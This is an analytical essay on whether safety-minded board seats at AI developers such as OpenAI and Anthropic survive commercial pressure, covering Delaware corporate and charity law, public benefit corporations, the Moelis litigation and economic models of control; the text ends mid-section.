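# How long safety-minded board representation lasts at AI developers under commercial pressure

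## What a board seat gives, and the ways it can be lost

Safety-minded board representation means giving people whose first concern is preventing serious harm a place in an AI developer's governance. They may have a seat on the board of directors, a right to choose some of the directors, or a lesser role in which they receive board papers and can give the board their views. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both set up such arrangements. Both have also taken very large sums from investors who expect a return, and Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Whether the arrangements survive this commercial pressure depends on what the role gives its holder and how many ways others can take it away.

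### What a board does

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In practice, it nearly always directs others. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists long-term plans, strategy, and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's own decisions. The board also approves major transactions, some of which need shareholders' consent too. Directors rely on managers for the rest, and have to review only the information that is material to their decision.

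Managers, rather than the board, decide on most model releases. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring such decisions to the board. A director at either company could plausibly serve for years without voting on a release.

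A safety-minded director is a board member with a reputation for putting the prevention of serious harm from AI ahead of commercial return, or one who got the seat through people with that priority. All directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. This includes safety-minded directors and designees, who are directors that a particular investor, donor or body has put forward.

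An appointment right is the legal right to choose one or more directors and, usually, to remove them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one through a special class of shares, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Many nonprofits instead have a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public purpose. This form lets directors consider more than shareholders' returns, but it does much less to compel any particular choice. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that it gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

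### One disputed release, seen from four positions

A role on or near a board can bring information, influence and control. Information means seeing papers, plans and test results. Influence means being able to change what others decide, by arguing, asking awkward questions or delaying. Control means having enough votes to settle the matter. Such a role usually doesn't bring all three, though people often speak of "a seat at the table" as if it did.

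A hypothetical developer has seven directors and is three weeks away from closing a funding round. Its testing team has found that the new model can sometimes break into ordinary company networks without help, and asks for six more weeks. The chief executive wants to launch now and monitor for misuse, because the investors set their price assuming the model would be on sale. Both positions are reasonable. Israel described the same tension to TIME, saying that having the best model on the market early brings a clear economic advantage, but more testing time gives more confidence that a launch is safe.

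A board observer may attend meetings and see papers but has no vote, and will learn of the dispute only if the company shares the papers. The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of American venture investors, publishes a model investors' rights agreement for start-up financing (NVCA, 2025). Its observer clause lets a company withhold material or send the observer out of the room to protect legal privilege, trade secrets or highly confidential information, to avoid competitive harm, or where the observer has a conflict of interest. A report on how well an AI model attacks networks could easily count as highly confidential. An observer who stays in the room can ask why the testers want six weeks. Gasaway and Winter, in *The Board Observer*, treat pointed questions like this as a real if indirect way of influencing a board, but the observer can do no more than ask them.

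A lone safety-minded director is better placed to find out what is going on. Delaware courts have held that directors generally have unfettered access to company information, as Gasaway and Winter note, so this director can ask for the testers' full report. But the director has only one vote of seven, and under the Delaware Code a majority of the directors present normally decides for the board. A board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so the director can force a meeting by refusing, which gains a few days and a discussion. This doesn't help if the chief executive can launch without a board vote. Going to the press is also difficult, because a director's fiduciary duties include keeping board information confidential, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2016) points out.

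Suppose instead that three of the seven directors are safety-minded. By default they cannot block anything, since the other four can outvote them. They become a blocking minority only for decisions where the company's charter or bylaws require a larger majority, say five of seven. If issuing new shares requires that majority, the three can hold up the funding round and offer their consent in exchange for six weeks of testing. They cannot order the delay themselves or veto the launch, because the launch doesn't need the board's approval.

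Investors' own vetoes also don't cover product launches. Those listed in Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post Moelis Ruling* apply to matters such as new shares, the actions of subsidiaries, staff share plans and debt.

Four safety-minded directors can order the delay, postpone the round or replace the chief executive, but investors may then withdraw, and staff whose savings are in company shares may side with the chief executive. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, as TIME recounted.

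### Where the commercial pressure comes from

In a funding round the company sells new shares and the buyers ask for rights along with them, so each round is also an occasion to renegotiate who sits on the board. According to Gasaway and Winter, the lead investor may get to designate a director, while the others usually get only an observer or quarterly updates. They cite a January 2024 survey in which 82% of venture funds reported using observers, and suggest that founders have become more reluctant to give up seats. Larger investors usually want regular accounts, the annual budget and a right to buy into later rounds in proportion to their holding, all of which are in NVCA's model investors' rights agreement. Investors also ask for vetoes, and the list tends to grow as a company raises more money, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*.

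AI developers need a lot of computing power, and the cloud companies that sell it often invest in them as well. TIME reported that by May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. An investor that competes with the developer has trouble taking a board seat, because American antitrust law forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, and courts and regulators have applied the ban to different people representing the same corporate investor. Gasaway and Winter explain that many such investors ask for a board observer instead. A supplier of computing power may not need even an observer, since it can slow or redirect the supply of a scarce resource without a board vote.

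Employee share sales, in which a company lets staff sell some of their shares to outside investors at an agreed price, put a board under pressure from its own employees. The buyers care about the price and reliable financial information, and they do not normally get a director. Under NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025), the model contract that allots board seats among shareholders, the right to designate a director does not transfer with the shares. But employees will know that a board is putting their money at risk if it delays a product or dismisses an executive shortly before a sale.

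Converting a nonprofit has wider effects, because it changes the whole structure at once. Investors typically want ordinary shares with uncapped returns and familiar governance. How much of a safety role survives a conversion depends on negotiation. OpenAI converted its commercial operations into a PBC in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reported that its nonprofit foundation kept a 26% stake and the authority to appoint and remove every director, although earlier proposals would have left it mostly making charitable grants.

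A stock market listing brings in shareholders who never negotiated with the founders and who can sell on any trading day. They tend to want familiar voting rights and a board that answers to them. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's public benefit duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. NVCA's model investors' rights agreement can bar existing holders from selling for up to 180 days after the offering, so a safety delay in that period would hurt holders who cannot sell.

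### How representation ends or empties

Some of the routes below take the person off the board. Others leave the person there with less and less to do.

- Expiry. A right can lapse on a date, at an event or when its holder's stake gets too small. Under the model voting agreement from NVCA, an investor keeps a seat only while it owns a set number of shares or a set percentage of the company, and the whole agreement ends at the first public offering. The percentage version is the harsher one in a company that keeps issuing shares, because the investor can fall below the line without selling anything.
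- Resignation. A Delaware director can leave at any time by giving notice. A new job, a conflict of interest or weariness at losing every vote may be reason enough.
- Removal. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director without giving a reason. Where the charter gives one class of shares its own director, only that class can do so, under Delaware Code.
- Dilution by new seats. One director in four is a serious presence and one in nine is not. The bylaws set the size of a Delaware board unless the charter fixes it, so adding chairs can be fairly easy.
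- A successor with other priorities. The seat survives and its purpose does not. Self-perpetuating boards are exposed to this because each new member then votes on the next. An outside body with an appointment right moves the problem up a level, to whoever picks the members of that body.
- Withheld information. Papers arrive late or thin, or a manager decides that a test result is not material. A company may also contest a director's access outright, as in the Oxbow Carbon case, which Raymond (2017), in *Directors and “Unfettered” Rights to Company Information*, describes: the judge had to consider whether an investor's designee had become adverse to the company and should lose access to its records. There is a second leak in the pipe. Kirkland & Ellis read Delaware law as letting a designee share information with the fund that put them forward unless something prohibits it, so a confidentiality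 clause could cut a safety body off from its own director.
- Decisions moved elsewhere. A Delaware board can hand most of its powers to a committee, which may have a single member. Managers can also settle a question before the board meets. A director outside the room keeps the seat and reads about the outcome.
- Override. This is a route by which other parties can cancel or amend a safety body's rights without its consent. In the model from NVCA, the company, the founders and a set share of the preferred stockholders can together amend the voting agreement. A named investor's seat is safe because a separate clause requires that investor's consent. Without the clause the others could amend the seat away, provided the change treated all investors alike.
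- Restructuring of the company. A sale, a merger or a conversion can leave the right attached to an entity that no longer matters. The same model agreement ends when someone buys the company, and an optional clause in it obliges minority holders to vote for a sale that the specified groups have approved.

A stock market listing can end several forms of board access at once. Seats that depend on the voting agreement lapse, observers lose their access, and the company can tell investors only what it files publicly. Gasaway and Winter call observers exceedingly rare in public companies. An appointment right in the charter does not lapse in this way, so how long a safety role lasts depends a good deal on which document establishes it.

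### Three tests of durability

Durability is how far a board role keeps three things over time, each of which can be tested: the seat, the information that comes with it and the power to change decisions.

The seat test covers whether the position or the appointment right still exists, who holds it and who could take it away. Charters and public filings usually show this. The information test is whether the holder hears of contested decisions before managers make them, and sees the underlying results as well as a summary. Outsiders mostly learn this from testimony or leaks. The influence test, the hardest of the three to apply, is whether the role still changes what the company does, by vote or by argument. A role can pass the seat test for years while failing the other two.

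A power is hardest to judge when its holder keeps it but never uses it. A committee with the right to halt releases may have halted none because managers expect its objections and fix problems beforehand, in which case the power is working well. But its members might never dare to use it, or no release may yet have been bad enough to halt. The public record would look the same in each case, and evidence that could distinguish them, such as a launch date that slipped after an objection, seldom comes out. As Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker, "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

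Even when directors use a power, that does not clearly prove they hold it securely. OpenAI's directors used theirs to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and most of those who voted to do so soon left the board. When a power has not been visibly used, outsiders can learn something from that only if independent evidence shows that the person in the role and the chief executive disagreed about a particular decision, and which of them gave way.

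## What corporate and charity law protects

The law protects a safety-minded director's seat better than any other part of the role. Most of the relevant rules are in Delaware's General Corporation Law, and many are defaults that a company can change in its charter, the founding document it files with the state, or in its bylaws, which are internal rules and usually easier to amend. A safety-minded director may therefore be very hard to remove at one company but keep the seat only as long as the large shareholders are content at another.

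### Who elects, removes and replaces a director

Under the default rule in the Delaware Code, shareholders elect directors by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win. Whoever holds most of the voting shares can fill every seat. A director who joined because the founders wanted someone from the AI safety field on the board has no right to another term, even if the board has long had such a member.

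Section 141 of the Delaware Code allows a company's charter to give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, for whatever term the charter states. The charter can also give a director more than one vote. On a board of seven, a safety-minded director with three votes would hold a third of the total if the other six had one each. The extra votes would also count in committees, unless the charter or bylaws provided otherwise.

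In an ordinary Delaware company, the power to vote out a director belongs to the shareholders, not the board. If one class of shareholders elects a director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause. The shareholders as a whole may still be able to remove that director for serious misconduct, and an obvious allegation would be that the director leaked board papers.

A court can also remove a director, but only in extreme cases, and displeasing investors is not sufficient grounds. The director must already have been convicted of a felony connected with their duties, or been found by a court to have breached the duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the company.

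Staggered terms give some further protection. A company can divide its directors into up to three groups and elect one group a year, and shareholders can then remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains that a hostile buyer has to win two annual elections in a row to take a majority of such a board, and up to thirteen months can pass between them. This delay helps every sitting director, whatever their priorities, but it doesn't protect a safety-minded director whose term has run out.

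By default, the remaining directors fill any empty seat and any new seats the company creates. If a lone safety-minded director resigns, colleagues who lost patience with that director may choose the successor. For a class seat, the other directors elected by the same class choose the successor, and if there are none, the class can hold a new election. By default, a departing director can vote on the successor only if the resignation takes effect at a future date rather than immediately.

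A grant letter protects a board seat much less than a class of shares does. Suppose a foundation makes a large grant to a nonprofit developer, and the grant letter provides that one of the foundation's staff will join the board. If the board later drops that person, the foundation may have a contract claim, but it has no vote to reinstate them. American courts have often been unwilling even to let donors enforce the terms of their gifts, so in practice a donor's leverage is mostly its ability to withhold the next grant. In Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that a donor who had not reserved a right to enforce a gift's conditions could not sue over them.

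A right in the charter is much easier to enforce, because any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an election or removal was valid and who holds the seat.

### Changing the charter

A right in the charter can still be removed by amendment. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out the amendment procedure for companies with shareholders. The board must adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. If the amendment would adversely change the powers, preferences or special rights of a class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it separately, even if the charter gives the class no vote on amendments.

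Corporate law protects an appointment right well. If a safety body owns all the shares of a class that elects three directors, the other shareholders can't remove that right on their own. If the body has already elected most of the board, an amendment to remove the right may never reach a shareholder vote.

Delaware courts read the class vote narrowly, however. Holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap argued that they were entitled to a class vote on charter amendments that shielded officers from some claims for damages. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in January 2024 because the right to sue officers belonged to shareholders generally and was not special to their class. A similar problem could arise if a company expands its board. A class entitled to elect "three directors" would still elect three if the board grew from five to nine, losing its majority, and a court might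 well find that nothing special to the class had changed. A right to elect "a majority of the directors" would avoid the problem.

Mergers are another gap, and probably a more dangerous one. Delaware courts treat a merger and a charter amendment as separate procedures, each with its own voting requirements, even when they have the same effect. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery refused preferred shareholders a class vote on a merger that would take away their rights, because their protection covered only amendments. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave a class its vote because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without such wording in the company's charter, a safety body could lose its board seats through a merger on which its class never voted.

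Founders can also require a larger majority for particular changes. Under section 242, a clause that requires, say, 80% of the votes can itself be repealed only with 80%. *House Bill 353* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) amended section 242, but *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026) explains that the change concerns votes to increase or decrease the number of authorised shares. The class vote on special rights is unchanged.

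Founders can also write a charter that lets shareholders weaken these protections. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes an override that lets a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders amend the Trust's rights without the trustees' consent.

### A right in a contract: the Moelis case

Many investors get governance rights through a contract with the company, which is quicker to negotiate than a charter amendment and easier to keep private. The litigation over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, tested what rights such a contract can grant.

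The investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, when it went public in 2014. Under the agreement, the board needed his consent for various actions, had limited discretion over its size and membership, and had to give him substantial representation on every committee (Akin Gump, *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists*, 2024). A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

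The Court of Chancery held most of these terms invalid in February 2024. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and a private agreement like the founder's is neither. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) points out that most or all of the terms would have been valid in the charter.

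The Delaware legislature responded that summer with Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code (*Powers*), which allows a company to promise shareholders that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. A developer could use it to promise a safety body not to release models above a certain capability level without that body's approval.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 decision because the pension fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The result depended on whether the terms were void or voidable. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that a voidable act can be ratified, or defended by pointing to a challenger's delay, but a void act cannot. An act is void only if the company had no lawful way of achieving the same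 thing. A charter amendment could have achieved what these terms did, so they were at worst voidable. The fund therefore had three years from 2014 to sue, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

The ruling makes old agreements harder to attack, but it gives little guidance on new ones. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid, and avoided the substance of section 122(18) as well. A safety body that relies on a contract today relies mainly on the wording of that section, which has some awkward limits:

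- It covers contracts with current or prospective shareholders. A foundation that has only made a grant is neither, although buying a few shares would presumably solve this.
- The contract can't contradict the charter, or do anything that Delaware law would forbid a charter to do.
- If the company breaks its promise, the safety body gets the remedies of contract law. Money is not much use to a body whose complaint is that a dangerous model has already gone out, so it would need a court order before the release.

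A contract can also expire or end at a stock market listing, as the model venture agreements do. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, advises founders to put control in the charter before they sell the first public share. It contrasts Anthropic, whose founders added a controlling share before the listing, with Cloudflare, whose founders ended up in court after trying to add such control seven years too late. The same advice applies to safety bodies, which usually have less bargaining power than founders, and it covers access to information as well as board seats. At Anthropic, the Trust elects directors under the charter, but most of the Trust's access to company information comes from an agreement.

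### What a designee may do, see and pass on

A designee has to use their own judgement on the company's behalf and can't simply vote as the sponsor wishes. The Court of Chancery applied this rule in *In re Trados* (2013). Venture capital funds had put several of their own people on the board of Trados, a translation software company. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers got $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred shareholders (largely the funds) got $52.2 million, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. The court held that the directors should have been seeking value for the ordinary shareholders, and that the funds' people had a conflict because they also owed duties to the funds. The directors still won, because the court found that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

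A foundation employee on an AI developer's board could be in a similar position. If the foundation believes the whole industry should slow down, and the employee votes to postpone a model for that reason alone, the employee has arguably put the foundation's aims ahead of the company's. The same vote is easy to defend, even in an ordinary corporation, if the employee cast it because testers found a serious flaw and a disaster would ruin the company. In a PBC, the employee can also weigh the harm to outsiders directly.

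Section 220(d) gives directors the right to see company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. A company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of one of its major shareholders, wanted papers about a financial restructuring that other directors had negotiated without him. The Court of Chancery ordered the company to produce them, including legal advice to the board.

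The court also described three situations in which a board may withhold legal advice from a director: the director agreed to this in advance, the board openly formed a committee that took its own advice, or the director and the company became so opposed that the director could no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers. A safety-minded director who threatens to sue over a release may therefore lose access to the legal advice about that release, which is a reason to ask for the papers before making the threat.

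*Kalisman* also supports a director's sharing information with a sponsor, at least where the sponsor is a shareholder and everyone understands that the director represents it. It's less clear that this extends to a sponsor without shares. A director who wanted to take papers to a regulator would have to rely on whistleblower law.

A safety body that owns shares can also inspect records itself, but it will see less than its director can. Section 220 gives shareholders a right to inspect a fixed list of records, including board minutes and the materials that directors received for their decisions. To get other records, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific documents are necessary. A shareholder is therefore unlikely to get test results that managers decided not to send to the board.

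The usual way to sideline a director without breaking the rules is to move decisions to a committee, since the board's majority chooses who sits on it. The majority could give a "deployment committee" every decision about releases, cloud contracts and safety spending, and leave the safety-minded directors off it. Those directors could still ask for the committee's records.

Some decisions have to stay with the full board. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee can't change the bylaws, or approve or recommend anything the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors. Mergers and most charter amendments therefore need the full board. Large private funding rounds usually do too, because they tend to create a new kind of preferred share, which requires amending the charter. Directors who are left off a committee still get to vote on these decisions.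 A charter that guaranteed them a place on every important committee would give them considerably more influence.

### Public benefit corporations

PBC status doesn't entitle anyone to a board seat. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, but doesn't rank that benefit against the other interests that directors must balance.

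The people these protections benefit can't enforce them. Under section 365, the public purpose creates no duty to members of the public, so someone harmed by a reckless release would have to rely on other law. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is a stake of roughly $10 billion.

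A stock market listing greatly reduces the stake that shareholders need to sue over a company's public purpose. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore gave many more investors standing to sue, even though listing is also the event that exposes the company most directly to commercial pressure. But an investor could easily use the same provision to complain that a board had given too much weight to safety, because shareholders' financial interests are part of the balance the board must strike.

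Giving up PBC status is easier than it used to be. It now takes an ordinary charter amendment, which requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting shares, plus a class vote if the change would harm a class's special rights. A founder who wants a higher threshold has to write it into the charter. A handbook on the website of the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) still lists an appendix on when section 363 requires a two-thirds vote, but the current section 363 contains no such rule and deals only with mergers involving nonprofits.

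### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Such a change can attract little notice, as it did at Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The company formed as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's in one respect. The Decoder wrote that xAI would need an outside assessment of its public impact every year and would have to publish a report.

xAI kept its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year. State records show that it ended the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relied on CNBC's reporting. A Dailymotion video summarizing CNBC's story credits the discovery to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group that accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. Experts cited in the video said that xAI never published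 the expected impact reports.

Few people seem to have noticed that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that had chosen that form, and Musk's own lawyer described it the same way in court filings against OpenAI that month.

The filing is good evidence that a company can drop the public benefit label without a public argument. It is weaker evidence about how xAI behaved, because nobody has shown that the company's decisions changed after May 2024. The filing also involved Nevada law, which critics say protects companies unusually well against their shareholders. A Delaware company with a separate safety class in its charter would be harder to change, but a Delaware public benefit corporation with standard terms and a friendly majority of shareholders could drop the label much as xAI did.

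### Nonprofits and the attorney general

A nonprofit has no shareholders who can claim its profits, which removes one source of pressure on the board, but it also has no shareholders who can vote out a bad board. On a self-perpetuating board, the directors are often the only members of the corporation with a vote, so a majority of them can remove a colleague. The board of an ordinary company can't do that. A safety-minded minority may therefore be less secure on a charity's board than in for-profit company seats elected by one class of shareholders.

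The board can usually change the charter by itself too. For a corporation without stock, section 242 requires only a majority vote of the whole governing body, unless the charter also requires outside approval. Founders could use the charter to give an outside body a veto, but they have to think of it in advance.

A charity's duty to its purpose is much stronger than a PBC's. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people in control of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. They may run a business and seek revenue, but they have no shareholders whose returns they must weigh against the purpose. If they rewrite the purpose, money already given for the old one may still have to be used for it. California's courts have been particularly strict about this, which matters because OpenAI is based there.

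Charity law also restricts restructuring. Section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a charity can't merge into a for-profit developer of that kind. But the section doesn't stop the charity from selling assets or accepting a smaller share of control.

Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose. The state's attorney general does so on their behalf and can investigate, negotiate or sue. When OpenAI planned to restructure, former employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect its charitable purpose, Fortune reported. Both attorneys general later let a revised plan proceed on conditions. If they had chosen not to act, the petitioners would have had little recourse.

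Sitting directors may have more options than outsiders. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority for departing from its purpose. Safety-minded directors who are always outvoted on a charity's board may therefore still be able to take the dispute to court. That is a good reason to stay on the board, but it may give the majority a reason to remove them before they sue.

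An attorney general has a duty to protect a charity's purpose and assets, but not any particular director's seat on the board. If a board replaces its most cautious members with people who sincerely believe that faster deployment serves humanity better, it probably hasn't broken the law.

### Does the law protect the mission?

The claim that the legal structure of a public benefit corporation (PBC) or nonprofit protects its mission depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

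The developer's mission is in a binding document, but the wording is often too broad to decide a dispute. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director who wants six more weeks of testing can quote that, and so can one who thinks a safer company should reach the market before its rivals.

The claim also assumes that the mission takes priority when it conflicts with profit. A charity's directors must put its purpose first, but PBC directors meet their duties under section 365 if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail that test. A board that read the safety report would probably pass whether it launched or waited.

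Legal protection for the mission also depends on consequences for ignoring it. Delaware companies can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, if directors have no conflict of interest, failing to balance the mission properly against other interests counts as neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. A court could still order the company to act differently, but in most public benefit corporations the directors would not pay anything themselves.

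Finally, legal protection depends on someone noticing when a company neglects its mission. A public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, which is a long time in AI development. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

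The law permits directors to protect the mission. When an ordinary Delaware company sells itself for cash, its directors generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can accept a lower offer from a buyer they trust more with a dangerous technology. These rules make a board that wants to put safety first much less likely to lose a lawsuit over it, but they give almost as much freedom to a board that would rather launch.

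A charter can close most of the gaps. It can give a safety body its own class of shares, extend the class vote to mergers, guarantee committee seats, and require public reports and a supermajority for amendments. Delaware law makes all of these provisions optional. Founders can easily include them when they form the company, but once they have sold voting shares, they need the investors' votes to add them.

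## What economic and legal theory predicts

A charter can protect a safety body well, but founders have to agree on its terms with investors whose money they need. Economists have modeled that negotiation and the later relationship between a board and the managers it oversees. Their models describe ordinary companies, so they need some adapting to apply to safety seats. They are useful mainly for identifying the conditions under which such a seat would weaken.

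### Control and the need for outside money

Founders and investors can't write a contract that covers every future decision. Hart (2001) points out in *Financial Contracting* that a computer manufacturer and a software company signing a deal in 1980 could not have included a clause about the rise of the internet. They could only agree on how to make decisions when something unexpected happened. An AI developer's founders are in much the same position with dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen yet.

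Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should have control when a founder has no money and an investor cares only about money. The founder also cares about what economists call a private benefit, which could be a safety mission or the pleasure of running a large company.

*Financial Contracting*, Goldstein's Wharton School lecture notes, gives a simplified version of the model. The founder needs to raise K. After the investment, circumstances turn out well or badly, and whoever has control chooses what to do. The investor receives y in money and the founder receives a private benefit l. The best choice overall is the one with the largest y + l, but the investor will put up the money only if the expected y is at least K. Many investors compete for the deal, so the founder has the bargaining power.

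In Goldstein's main example, the founder always wants to expand and the investor never does. When the founder is safety-minded, the investor is more likely than the founder to want to press ahead. The table below uses invented payoffs, in billions of dollars, for a new AI model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

| The AI model is | Choice | Investor's money (y) | Founder's private benefit (l) | Total |
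|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Launch | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Safe | Hold back | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Dangerous | Launch | 12 | −10 | 2 |
| Dangerous | Hold back | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A founder with full control would rather hold back whether the AI model is safe or dangerous. Launching a safe model would bring in an extra 10, though, and the founder can offer to launch in return for all of it. The investor ends up with 6 or 4, which is 5 on average. If the investor has control, the company launches either way and the investor averages 14. The founder would gladly pay to stop a dangerous launch, but can't afford to cover the 8 that the investor would lose. If they split control so that the investor decides about safe models and the founder about dangerous ones, the investor averages 10 and the company makes the best choice each time.

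A founder who needs up to 5 can therefore keep control, and one who needs between 5 and 10 has to share it. A founder who needs between 10 and 14 has to give up control, and the dangerous model is released. A bonus for choosing well would shift these limits somewhat, but it would reduce the investor's return.

Theory predicts that control will move away from safety-minded directors and towards investors as a company needs more outside money relative to what those investors expect to earn. A developer with fast-growing revenue might raise $30 billion and concede almost nothing, while a struggling one might give up a board seat to raise $3 billion.

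The split arrangement resembles debt, where creditors gain control when a company is in trouble. A safety body that takes over release decisions once a model crosses a danger threshold would work similarly. But both sides must be able to verify the event that shifts control, and a dangerous capability is much harder to verify than a missed loan payment, especially when the managers run the tests. In addition, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment* showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result on this kind of split holds only under an additional condition.

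### Who has the information

A safety body that keeps formal control may still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who can always overrule a subordinate but often knows less. One example in the paper is a board and its managers.

The board would gain B from its own preferred project. If the chief executive's preferred project goes ahead instead, the board gets αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. With effort, the board learns enough to choose for itself with probability E, and the chief executive does so with probability e. An informed board picks its own project. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed chief executive proposes, because αB is better than nothing. Before the cost of its effort, the board can expect:

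EB + (1 − E)eαB

The board always has the legal right to decide, but the chief executive has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the board knows enough to decide and e is the probability that the chief executive does. If, for example, part-time directors have E = 0.2 and a full-time chief executive has e = 0.9, the chief executive decides 72% of the time, the board decides 20% of the time, and neither knows enough to act in the remaining 8%.

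Raising E also lowers e, because managers have less reason to investigate projects the more often the board overrules them. A safety-minded board may accept fewer launch proposals, but it should be concerned if managers also stop looking for problems.

A board has less control when decisions are rushed. Aghion and Tirole found that a superior is more likely to approve a proposal without checking it when the decision is urgent or when the superior has too many subordinates to supervise. They mention that directors who wait for the annual report usually have to accept it. When several people share the benefit of checking, each may also leave the work to the others, so a lone safety-minded director can easily end up as the only one reading the test results.

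The model assumes that the board prefers an unexamined proposal to no project, which fits safety decisions badly because a safety-minded board could think that some launches are worse than no launch. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed board can then withhold approval until managers produce evidence that rules out the harmful option. This gives a safety majority a lot of leverage even when it knows little, but only if the board can verify the evidence. A lone director lacks this leverage because they can't withhold the board's approval.

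They also considered a superior who lets managers go ahead and can reverse them later at a cost. The superior steps in only when the expected loss is greater than that cost. A committee that can halt a release is in a similar position if managers have already announced the date and signed up customers. Directors with moderate doubts would let the release go ahead, so halts should be rare even where directors and managers often disagree.

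### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Directors get much of their information from the chief executive, who may have reasons to withhold it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the fact that boards both advise and monitor managers. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere.

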